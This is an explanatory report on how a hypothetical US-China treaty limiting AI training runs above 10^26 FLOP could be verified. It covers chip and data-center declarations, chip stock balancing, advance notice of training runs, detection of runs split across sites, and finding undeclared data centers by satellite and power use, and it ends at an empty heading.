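# Verifying an AI treaty through declarations, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers

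## What has to be checked, and by what means

Verifying an AI treaty means gathering and judging evidence on whether its signatories comply. The idea comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what governments declare about their nuclear material, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces directly. Researchers have studied similar methods for advanced AI in earnest only since about 2023. No AI treaty with verification is known to be in force, so every AI inspection scheme is still a proposal, and practical experience comes from nuclear, chemical and missile agreements. Verification ends with a finding, and deciding what to do about a breach is enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, points out that the IAEA mostly leaves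 enforcement to states by reporting to the UN Security Council.

In August 2026, Mark Daley proposed a hypothetical treaty as a test case in the online magazine War on the Rocks. It would require the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation, and would forbid larger runs that had not been declared and monitored. Daley left the amount open. The reference agreement used from here on sets it at 10^26 operations. It forbids undeclared runs above that threshold, but a party may train a model of any size if it declares the run in advance.

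In Daley's version, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat, usually called an inspectorate, would compare reported chip use with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a breach, it would request managed access, a visit under rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets. The two-party form is a simplification because a real regime would also need the other states that host relevant chips and cloud services.

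The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to report AI incidents to each other, but neither has announced declarations, inspections or any other check on training runs. They announced the dialogue and a channel for incident reports in late September 2026, in parallel statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one general sentence on AI safety and human control. The US Treasury Secretary later described an understanding that humans must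 take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

### Why the parties might want checks

Baker and colleagues argue that a state that is careful with its own AI systems while its rival is not weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards of the rival's systems. Under the reference agreement, a party that honestly declares its runs would also reveal its timetable, and would get nothing in return if the other side hid its own. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore expect states to agree more readily on rules they can reliably verify. They want methods that are very likely to detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification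 of Frontier AI*, likewise suggest that confidence in the other side's compliance could let the two countries agree on more.

There may be a commercial motive too. US export controls on high-end AI chips block harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues think reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some blanket bans.

According to Daley, advance warning suits both governments if each expects development to continue, neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise might outweigh the gains from secrecy. The bargain fails if a large enough lead would be decisive. The laggard may still welcome warning, but the leader has no reason to give it, and better inspections cannot change that. Which case describes the present rivalry is debatable. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security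 Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he considers an obstacle to cooperation. By Daley's reasoning, that closeness should help, because neither side can count on keeping a lead.

Even willing parties have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, since seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments about tolerable uncertainty and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice, and Baker and colleagues mention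 90 percent confidence as one level a verifier might accept.

### Training runs, chips and power

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters step by step until its outputs improve. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed. The reference agreement's threshold applies to the total, so a slow cluster can exceed it by running for long enough.

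The threshold is ten times the roughly 10^25 FLOP that, according to Wasil and colleagues, it took to train the most powerful systems of 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals. Four of them would forbid training outright above a set limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

AI chips are processors built to do very many such operations in parallel. Their computing power is commonly measured against Nvidia's H100, so a chip that computes twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of chips under one operator's control, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, or about a kilowatt each, including supporting equipment. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls over time because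 newer chips compute more per watt.

With these units, the treaty's threshold of 10^26 operations can be converted into something an inspector could look for. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 performs 4 × 10^19 per second and reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The assumed rate is well below the H100's rated peak because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data.

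| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | about 8 years |

A violator can therefore trade size against time. The largest cluster in the table is hard to hide but could finish within a month, perhaps before anyone has arranged a visit. A cluster a tenth of the size is easier to hide (satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts), but it has to stay secret for most of a year while people come and go and its electricity use is metered. A useful estimate of any detection method has to include both the smallest site it can find and how long it takes to find it.

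The threshold will become outdated because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. In a few years, a compliant run could produce a model that the parties would have wanted to hear about. Baker and colleagues think it is probably unworkable to prevent violations of a fixed computation threshold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

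### Declared and undeclared activity

Verifiers have to check whether a party's declared activities are what it says they are, and whether it has left anything undeclared. Inspectors call these the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and split each question in two, giving four subgoals. The examples in the last column apply these subgoals to the reference agreement.

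| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of computing power are declared accurately | A company reports a large training run as routine service to customers |
| 1.B | Accurately declared uses have the properties the rules require | A laboratory describes its run truthfully, but only after starting it |
| 2.A | Declared clusters do no undeclared large-scale work | A company trains a model on chips that it has reported as idle |
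| 2.B | No undeclared large cluster exists | A ministry fits out an old factory with 10,000 chips, or an unlisted hall inside a known data center |

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. How much work each involves depends on the treaty. Subgoal 1.B takes little work under the reference agreement, which requires only timely notice, but would take much more under a treaty that required every large model to pass safety tests.

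A violator needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest subgoal. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 times in 100 but find a hidden cluster only 20 times in 100, a government free to choose would build the hidden cluster. A party could also split a violation across subgoals. It could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a run on unreported time at a declared site and the same amount at a hidden one, staying below a threshold of 10^26 at each site while the whole run exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, for instance setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall figure, so that either part of that run would exceed it.

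Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, instead divide the job into three tasks based on the status of the chips. Verifiers must make sure that new chips go from the factory into monitored facilities (they call this preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition), find existing chips outside those facilities (detecting hidden capacity), and make sure that chips already under monitoring don't do forbidden work (preventing escape from the control regime). The third task covers Baker's subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, while the first two split subgoal 2.B into the flow of new chips and the stock of old ones.

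That split is useful to a designer because the two parts interact. If an inspectorate could follow every new chip from the factory, it would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention went to preventing escape. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first if the threshold is lowered, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Their scheme also includes measures that go beyond verification, such as remote kill-switches and halts to chip production. It covers only technical feasibility and leaves out how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic controls work, which is much of the problem under the reference agreement.

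### The channels and the access each one needs

Baker and colleagues sort the ways to verify a treaty into six layers, each of which could in principle serve all four subgoals: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record power use and similar data, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three are devices on or near the chips that can help check what a cluster runs. This report covers the methods that depend on people and institutions. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the devices until research has advanced a good deal. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret violation and how loyal they are.

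The channels a verifier can use in practice depend first on whose permission it needs. A declaration, which is a party's formal statement of its facilities, chips or training runs, requires the state's consent and a domestic law that binds the companies. Most of the other channels exist to check declarations.

Several channels work without the suspected state's agreement. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat, while aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the airspace. A government can search its own and its partners' customs and bank records for movements of chips and money. Anyone can check building permits, sales records, job advertisements and scientific papers where these are public. Intelligence services can add evidence from human sources, intercepted communications and hacked computer networks, but this evidence is hard to show to third parties. Utility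 records can reveal a large, steady electricity load, but someone has to get them from the utility or steal them.

Inspections need consent and usually a legal right to enter private premises, though it is disputed whether governments would grant that right. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared data center, chip factory or laboratory under agreed rules. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center but cannot see what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues think that these inspections probably could not expose a forbidden training run unless the chips logged their own activity. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not. The state has to accept such visits before it knows where or when they will take place.

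Interviews can reveal contradictions between what a company declares and what its engineers remember doing. The verifier needs access to named people, and those people must feel able to speak.

Whistleblowing requires the least from the suspected government, at least in theory. An employee who knows of a violation needs a safe way to reach the verifier and some protection afterwards. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing, like satellites, as a method a state can use unilaterally. That seems generous, because they concede that a determined government could physically or electronically cut its employees off from any outside authority, and the remedy they suggest, regular in-person interviews, would need that government's permission.

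## Declaring data centers, chips and training runs

Arms control agreements often start with an exchange of lists. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. The START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites these precedents for a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work toward AI far beyond human ability. The draft is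 much stricter than the reference agreement, but its articles on chips and training runs cover most of the choices a drafter would face.

A declaration can be useful even when it is false. If inspectors find a large cluster that a country left off its list, they have found a breach without having to prove what the chips were computing. Without a duty to declare, the same discovery would show only that the country has another data center.

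### Who declares, and above what size

Under the MIRI draft, anyone who holds a large cluster reports it to the national authorities, and the government sends a combined register to an international technical body. The United States passed a law in 1998 to bind its own companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Commerce Department regulations set out the detailed requirements.

One company may own the chips, another the building, and a third may rent computing time to train a model. Whoever has custody of the chips should declare them, since a customer who rents time cannot count the machines. Only the developer knows how large a planned training run will be, so the developer should declare it. The state has to declare its own clusters, including military ones, because a government that meant to cheat would probably use those.

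Published proposals differ a thousandfold in how large a training run must be before they would regulate it. The table uses a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. It gives limits on cluster speed as numbers of H100s, based on the chip's rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second. It covers the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

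| Proposal | Monitor or license runs above | Ban runs above | Monitor or license clusters above | Ban clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
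| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is tentative, because their text mentions 10^25 only as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals cite. Miotti's position has also changed. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT, while the 2025 plan would license runs up to a thousand times larger.

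None of these numbers is based on a known point at which AI becomes dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. MIRI therefore set its ban a little below the computation used for existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training. They can estimate computation before they start.

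The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training runs. MIRI estimates that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably cannot be monitored reliably.

The reference agreement has a much higher threshold for runs, so its register can also have a higher minimum cluster size. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that a developer will want to finish a training run within about 18 months, before the rest of the field moves on. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 months takes about 5,300 H100s. A minimum of 5,000 H100s would be too lax, because a violator could link two undeclared clusters of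 3,000. With a minimum of 1,000, the violator would need to link at least six sites, each just under the limit. With a minimum of 16, the violator would need more than 330.

A starting threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents seems like a reasonable compromise. Based on estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 1,300 and 30,000 data centers of all kinds worldwide are at least that large. This uncertainty is one reason to begin with a declaration.

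The treaty also has to define a cluster, or an operator could describe one hall of 10,000 chips as eleven clusters of about 900. The MIRI draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if they are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same task over a network. It forbids owners from splitting clusters or rotating chips among sites to stay below the limit.

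### The register: contents, updates and readers

Scher and colleagues would require declarations to give each covered cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Verifiers could compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. The connections show which chips could train a single model together. Chip types matter because a register that recorded only H100-equivalents would not show whether an operator had replaced two older chips with one newer chip and moved the old pair elsewhere.

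The list omits the owner's name and the site's power capacity, and both would be worth adding. An inspectorate could use the name to trace purchases and could compare the power figure with satellite images and electricity records. If a site declares 10,000 H100-equivalents but has cooling and substations for 40 megawatts, its owner is either planning to expand or hiding something.

The first register would be due 120 days after the MIRI treaty took effect, with updates at least every 90 days. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval. Broken chips would be counted as working until the technical body had overseen and certified their destruction. Without this rule, the easiest way to explain a missing chip would be to say it had been scrapped.

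Those 120 days may be optimistic. An appendix to the same draft describes a slower timetable, in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest over two years. Starting with the largest sites would bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because a few facilities hold the great majority of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any staged approach also gives governments more time to hide chips. The reference agreement would avoid the slowest part of this timetable because its register starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents.

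Even a perfect register shows little about how chips are used. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run between two updates without any chips being moved. Because the register shows only the most training a party could have done, notices of training runs have to cover the training it actually did.

Who can see the register is as much a political question as a technical one, partly because a list of important data centers could also serve as a list of military targets. START I kept its site data classified. For an early stage of cooperation, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China confidentially give each other the locations and capacities of their data centers every year, but no model parameters or algorithms. The inspectorate and the two governments need the full register to check it. Other states and the public could receive national totals,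 which would still let outside researchers point out figures that look wrong. Similarly, IAEA staff must protect industrial secrets, but the agency still publishes regular detailed reports.

### Balancing the chips

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a facility should have with the material it does have, and they call the difference "material unaccounted for". The same bookkeeping works for a country's AI chips:

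opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapping = expected closing stock

An inspectorate would subtract the closing stock it can confirm from the expected stock. Chips should be easier to account for than uranium powder or plutonium solution, where measurement errors leave a small difference even at a plant that has diverted nothing. Chips come in whole units, many with serial numbers, so every discrepancy has a cause that someone could in principle find.

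Suppose that an invented country, Norland, uses only H100s and reports the following for one year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 |
| Domestic production | + 60,000 |
| Imports | + 190,000 |
| Exports | − 30,000 |
| Certified scrapping | − 8,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 612,000 |
| Closing stock in the register | 594,000 |
| Unexplained gap | 18,000 |

The gap is under 3 percent of the expected stock, but 18,000 H100s in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 161 days. The danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so a country with a large stock has to keep much more accurate records than a country with a small one.

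Several ordinary mistakes could produce this gap, and so could a violation.

| Possible explanation | Innocent or guilty | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips left the exporter in December and arrived in January | Innocent | Shipping papers and the next quarter's register |
| Universities and small firms hold them in clusters below 1,000 | Innocent, unless someone has linked the clusters | Sales records and a sample of visits |
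| Operators threw away broken chips without a certificate | Innocent but a breach of the rules | Repair logs and warranty claims |
| Customs counted the same servers twice | Innocent | Serial numbers |
| A dealer smuggled them abroad | Guilty, though perhaps not the government | Resale records and the other country's balance |
| A ministry installed them in an undeclared facility | Guilty | Purchase records, interviews and a challenge inspection |

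Small clusters would cause a discrepancy every year, because the balance covers all chips while the register covers only those in large clusters. Norland would have to estimate the rest or require dealers to report their sales. Suppose it shows that 9,000 of the missing chips were in transit and 5,500 belong to universities. The remaining 3,500 would take more than two years to complete a forbidden run, so an inspectorate might not pursue them yet. It should still carry the figure forward, since a patient government could hide 3,500 chips every year.

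Norland's books can balance even if it is hiding chips. Smuggled chips would appear neither among its imports nor in its closing stock. A false scrapping certificate or a secret production line would also leave the books balanced. Trading partners' records can expose some of these tricks. If Norland reports importing 190,000 chips and its suppliers report exporting 210,000 to Norland, somebody has to explain the other 20,000.

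The initial inventory of chips is the hardest part of a declaration to trust, because any chips missing from it will stay out of the records permanently. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves about 4.5 million for governments to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If so, the Chinese government might submit an incomplete inventory in good faith, and the United States could not easily tell whether the omissions were deliberate. Both sides would therefore need a period to correct the initial inventory without penalty.

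### Advance notice of training runs

The MIRI draft requires a party to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body's staff could examine this material under supervision but not take copies away. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each government could block the other's projects.

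The reference agreement requires notice but not approval, so a much shorter form would be enough. It could list the developer, the sites and chips, the planned start and finish, the expected total compute in FLOP, and any existing model the run will build on. The parties could keep their code and data private.

The form also needs a rule for counting operations. Chips can work faster when they store numbers less precisely, so the same training run can look larger or smaller depending on which operations count. The MIRI draft uses whichever is higher, the number of operations in the format the developer used or the equivalent number in a common 16-bit format. MIRI acknowledges that the technical definitions still need work.

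Requiring notice of a training run "before it starts" is too vague, since a notice sent one minute ahead would comply. Thirty days' notice would give the other party time to ask questions and arrange a visit while the run was still going on. Developers would object that they often decide faster than that. One compromise is to accept provisional notices, with exact dates to follow. Each notice should cover one run at named sites and lapse if the run doesn't begin within a set period, so that a party can't comply by announcing that all its data centers may train a very large model at any time next year.

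Plans also change during training. A laboratory may start a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which needs no notice, and then decide to continue because the model is still improving. The treaty could require notice as soon as the forecast passes 10^26 FLOP, and in any case before the run itself reaches that level. Requiring notice from half the threshold would be safer, in line with the buffer Baker and colleagues suggest. For other changes, the MIRI draft approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any it makes. Under the reference agreement, a developer could report any new site, large increase in computation or long delay, and then give a final total when the run ends.

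These totals can then be used to account for a data center's computing time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which the operator records what its chips have done, the verifier checks the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. At the useful speed assumed here, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for at least 147 million of them, or 68 percent, to rule out a secret run of that size in that period. The hard part is checking that the recorded work took place. One method is to repeat a sample of it in a data center that both sides trust, but none exists yet.

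### What domestic law has required

The European Union has the closest existing equivalent to a notice of a training run. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, the provider has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice may arrive before training ends, but the law does not require it before training begins. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

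In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came closer to a treaty declaration. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports on current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and extended them to activities planned for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

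U.S. states have focused on developers' safety practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all covered developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to announce a training run in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that the governor vetoed an earlier California bill with a compute threshold.

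The most useful model for declaring data centers themselves may be the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. It requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on matters such as ownership, location, floor area, installed power and electricity use. That threshold corresponds to roughly 500 H100s, which is lower than the threshold for the register proposed here for the reference agreement. Operators don't have to list their AI chips, but a treaty party could add chips to the same forms fairly easily. The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection. States would find that exemption harder to give up, and a treaty that kept it would leave out the sites where a state could most easily hide a training run.

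### Runs split among sites and providers

A reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Bank customers, for example, sometimes divide a large payment into several small ones to avoid a report, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist describe three ways an AI developer could similarly avoid reporting a training run: train the model in successive stages under different accounts, train it at several sites at once and combine the results, or disguise the training as some other kind of work.

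Training in stages changes little about the technical work, so they consider it the most straightforward option. Training at several sites is harder because the chips normally have to exchange a lot of data. The experiments they cite cut this communication about 500-fold, but used models of at most a billion parameters and only four groups of eight H100s. It was still unknown whether the method works as well for the largest models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that it will, with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verifiers must cover small data centers too.

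Seferis and Fist argue that detecting evasion is probably feasible if fewer than ten cloud providers can support the largest runs. Providers already know who their customers are, which machines they reserve and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. If providers reported large jobs to a central body, that body could look for jobs that were part of the same run. Customers could be listed by code number so that competitors would not learn their plans. Seferis and Fist would count the scheme as a success even if it missed some attempts, provided that evasion stretched a run from 18 months to three years or more, because by then the resulting model would be out of date.

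Reporting by cloud providers is a good safeguard against a private company that wants to avoid a national regulator, but it is much less convincing against a government. A state that controlled the cloud provider could give several projects false customer records or leave their jobs out of the reports. Under the reference agreement, each party would rely on data from companies that the other party can command.

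A treaty can define training compute so that dividing a run into stages does not change its declared size. Aguirre's definition in *Keep the Future Human* does this by including all the earlier computation that contributed to a model, even the work of other AI systems that produced its training data. To detect a split run, verifiers could add up the unexplained chip-hours at all of a party's sites instead of judging each site separately. Two data centers with 40 million unexplained H100-hours each would both pass if judged separately, but together they would have more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings for much the same reason, because the size of a single building is less informative if many buildings can work as one.

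### How the threshold loses its meaning

Even if everyone reported honestly, the threshold would gradually cover less of what the parties care about. One reason is that more training now happens after the initial phase. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Much of the computation can go into producing the attempts, which looks like the ordinary work of answering users. If a treaty counted only the steps that change the model's parameters, a large reinforcement learning project could fall below the threshold.

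The MIRI draft defines a training run to include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of finished models, a tenth of its limit for new ones. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download and build on the ones whose developers have released the parameters. Aguirre's rule would also count the attempts, but it stops counting where a human has made "a significant change to the input", and two governments could argue for years about what is significant. MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand less about how later training affects capabilities than about how initial training does.

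More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem for the reference agreement. Both MIRI papers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and MIRI thinks more recent data point to a faster decline. At a factor of three, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the treaty is signed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach that capability at signing, but could reach it in 36 days four years later. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation roughly sevenfold by itself.

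Limits on computation would do little to stop algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined a catalog of past improvements and estimated how many would have been possible under various caps. Even a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft therefore bans some AI research. The reference agreement has no such ban, and verifying one would require monitoring the work of individual scientists.

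The other response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that would meet regularly and compare models on a broad set of tests. When a new model matched an older one with less computation, the panel would reduce the threshold. They point to the EU, where the Commission can change its 10^25 figure without full parliamentary approval. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

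That veto could freeze the threshold just when one party benefits from leaving it unchanged. The treaty could instead lower the threshold by two-thirds each year unless both governments voted to keep it. But the minimum size for the register would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. If it began at 1,000 H100-equivalents, it would be about 12 after four years. That is below even the limit of 16 that MIRI doubts anyone can reliably monitor.

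## Finding data centers by satellite and power use

A register can't show which sites a party left off it, so finding them takes a separate search, which would naturally start with satellites. Several arms control treaties forbid the parties to interfere with each other's satellites, and the reference agreement would need the same clause. Electricity records can provide further evidence of undeclared sites.

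Analysts first screen a whole region for large building works or unusual cooling equipment. They remove sites already in the register and shortlist buildings with no other known explanation. They then check each one against sharper images, building permits or electricity records. Finally, they estimate how many chips each site could hold, since a very small site may not be worth an inspection.

The research group Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* how it builds its public database of large AI data centers. In one example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then looked over satellite images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

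In that case a report had told them which county to search. Finding a site without such a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes optical images as better suited to following construction than to finding data centers from scratch. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. That figure isn't a detection rate, because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and much of the missing capacity is probably in places that nobody has tried to hide.

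### What images show during construction and operation

Free optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers 10 meters of ground, show cleared land and the outlines of big buildings. Picking out substations and generators takes pixels of about 50 centimeters, and seeing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller takes 30 centimeters or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million, so a search has to begin with the free, coarser images.

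Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. Infrared satellites record heat. The table shows roughly what each can contribute.

| Stage | Optical | Radar | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the land | Bare earth, new roads, a perimeter | Disturbed ground | Nothing distinctive |
| Foundations and steel | The outline of the halls, sometimes the planned rows of racks | Steel frames | Nothing distinctive |
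| Roof and walls | A large, flat, pale roof, much like a warehouse's | The finished outline | Nothing distinctive |
| Fitting out | Cooling units, backup generators, a substation | Large outdoor equipment | Little until testing begins |
| Operation | Turning fans, vapor over cooling towers, parked cars | Little change | Warm cooling equipment |

Heat is the most direct sign that a building is in use, but the resolution of many infrared satellites is too low to show it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the resolution of thermal images from the American satellite Landsat 8 at 100 meters, which means each pixel covers 10,000 square meters. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so its heat would blend with the heat of its surroundings. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 has a resolution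 of 3.5 meters, so its image of the same building could contain about 160 pixels. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started up, but a verifier could rarely fly a drone over a rival's territory.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing to operation. Clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was structurally complete by February 2025. In June 2025 Epoch judged that this building was operating because some of its cooling tower fans had left colored smears in a satellite image. The satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each. In March 2026 there seemed to be vapor above that building's towers. Another building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch counted this second building as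 operational only in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the campus at only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. At the useful speed assumed earlier, Horinger could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days.

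Twenty months passed between the first clearing and the first working building. Verifiers who photographed the region every three months would have had at least six chances to notice the project before it could train anything. A party that fitted out an existing factory would skip the early stages and give much less warning.

Inspectors can also use satellite images to check a developer's claims about its progress. Khazna, an Emirati company, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from 3 April and found that the builders had not finished the foundations. The steel neared completion only around August. The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but inspectors who relied on the press release would have had the wrong timetable.

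IAEA analysts also use satellite images to compare nuclear sites with governments' declarations and to prepare inspections. But reactors are easier to spot than small data centers. Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. The plant's capacity was about 5,900 megawatts, nearly 600 times the power used by a cluster of 10,000 H100s. A small data center is more like a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, which can fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

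### Cooling equipment and capacity estimates

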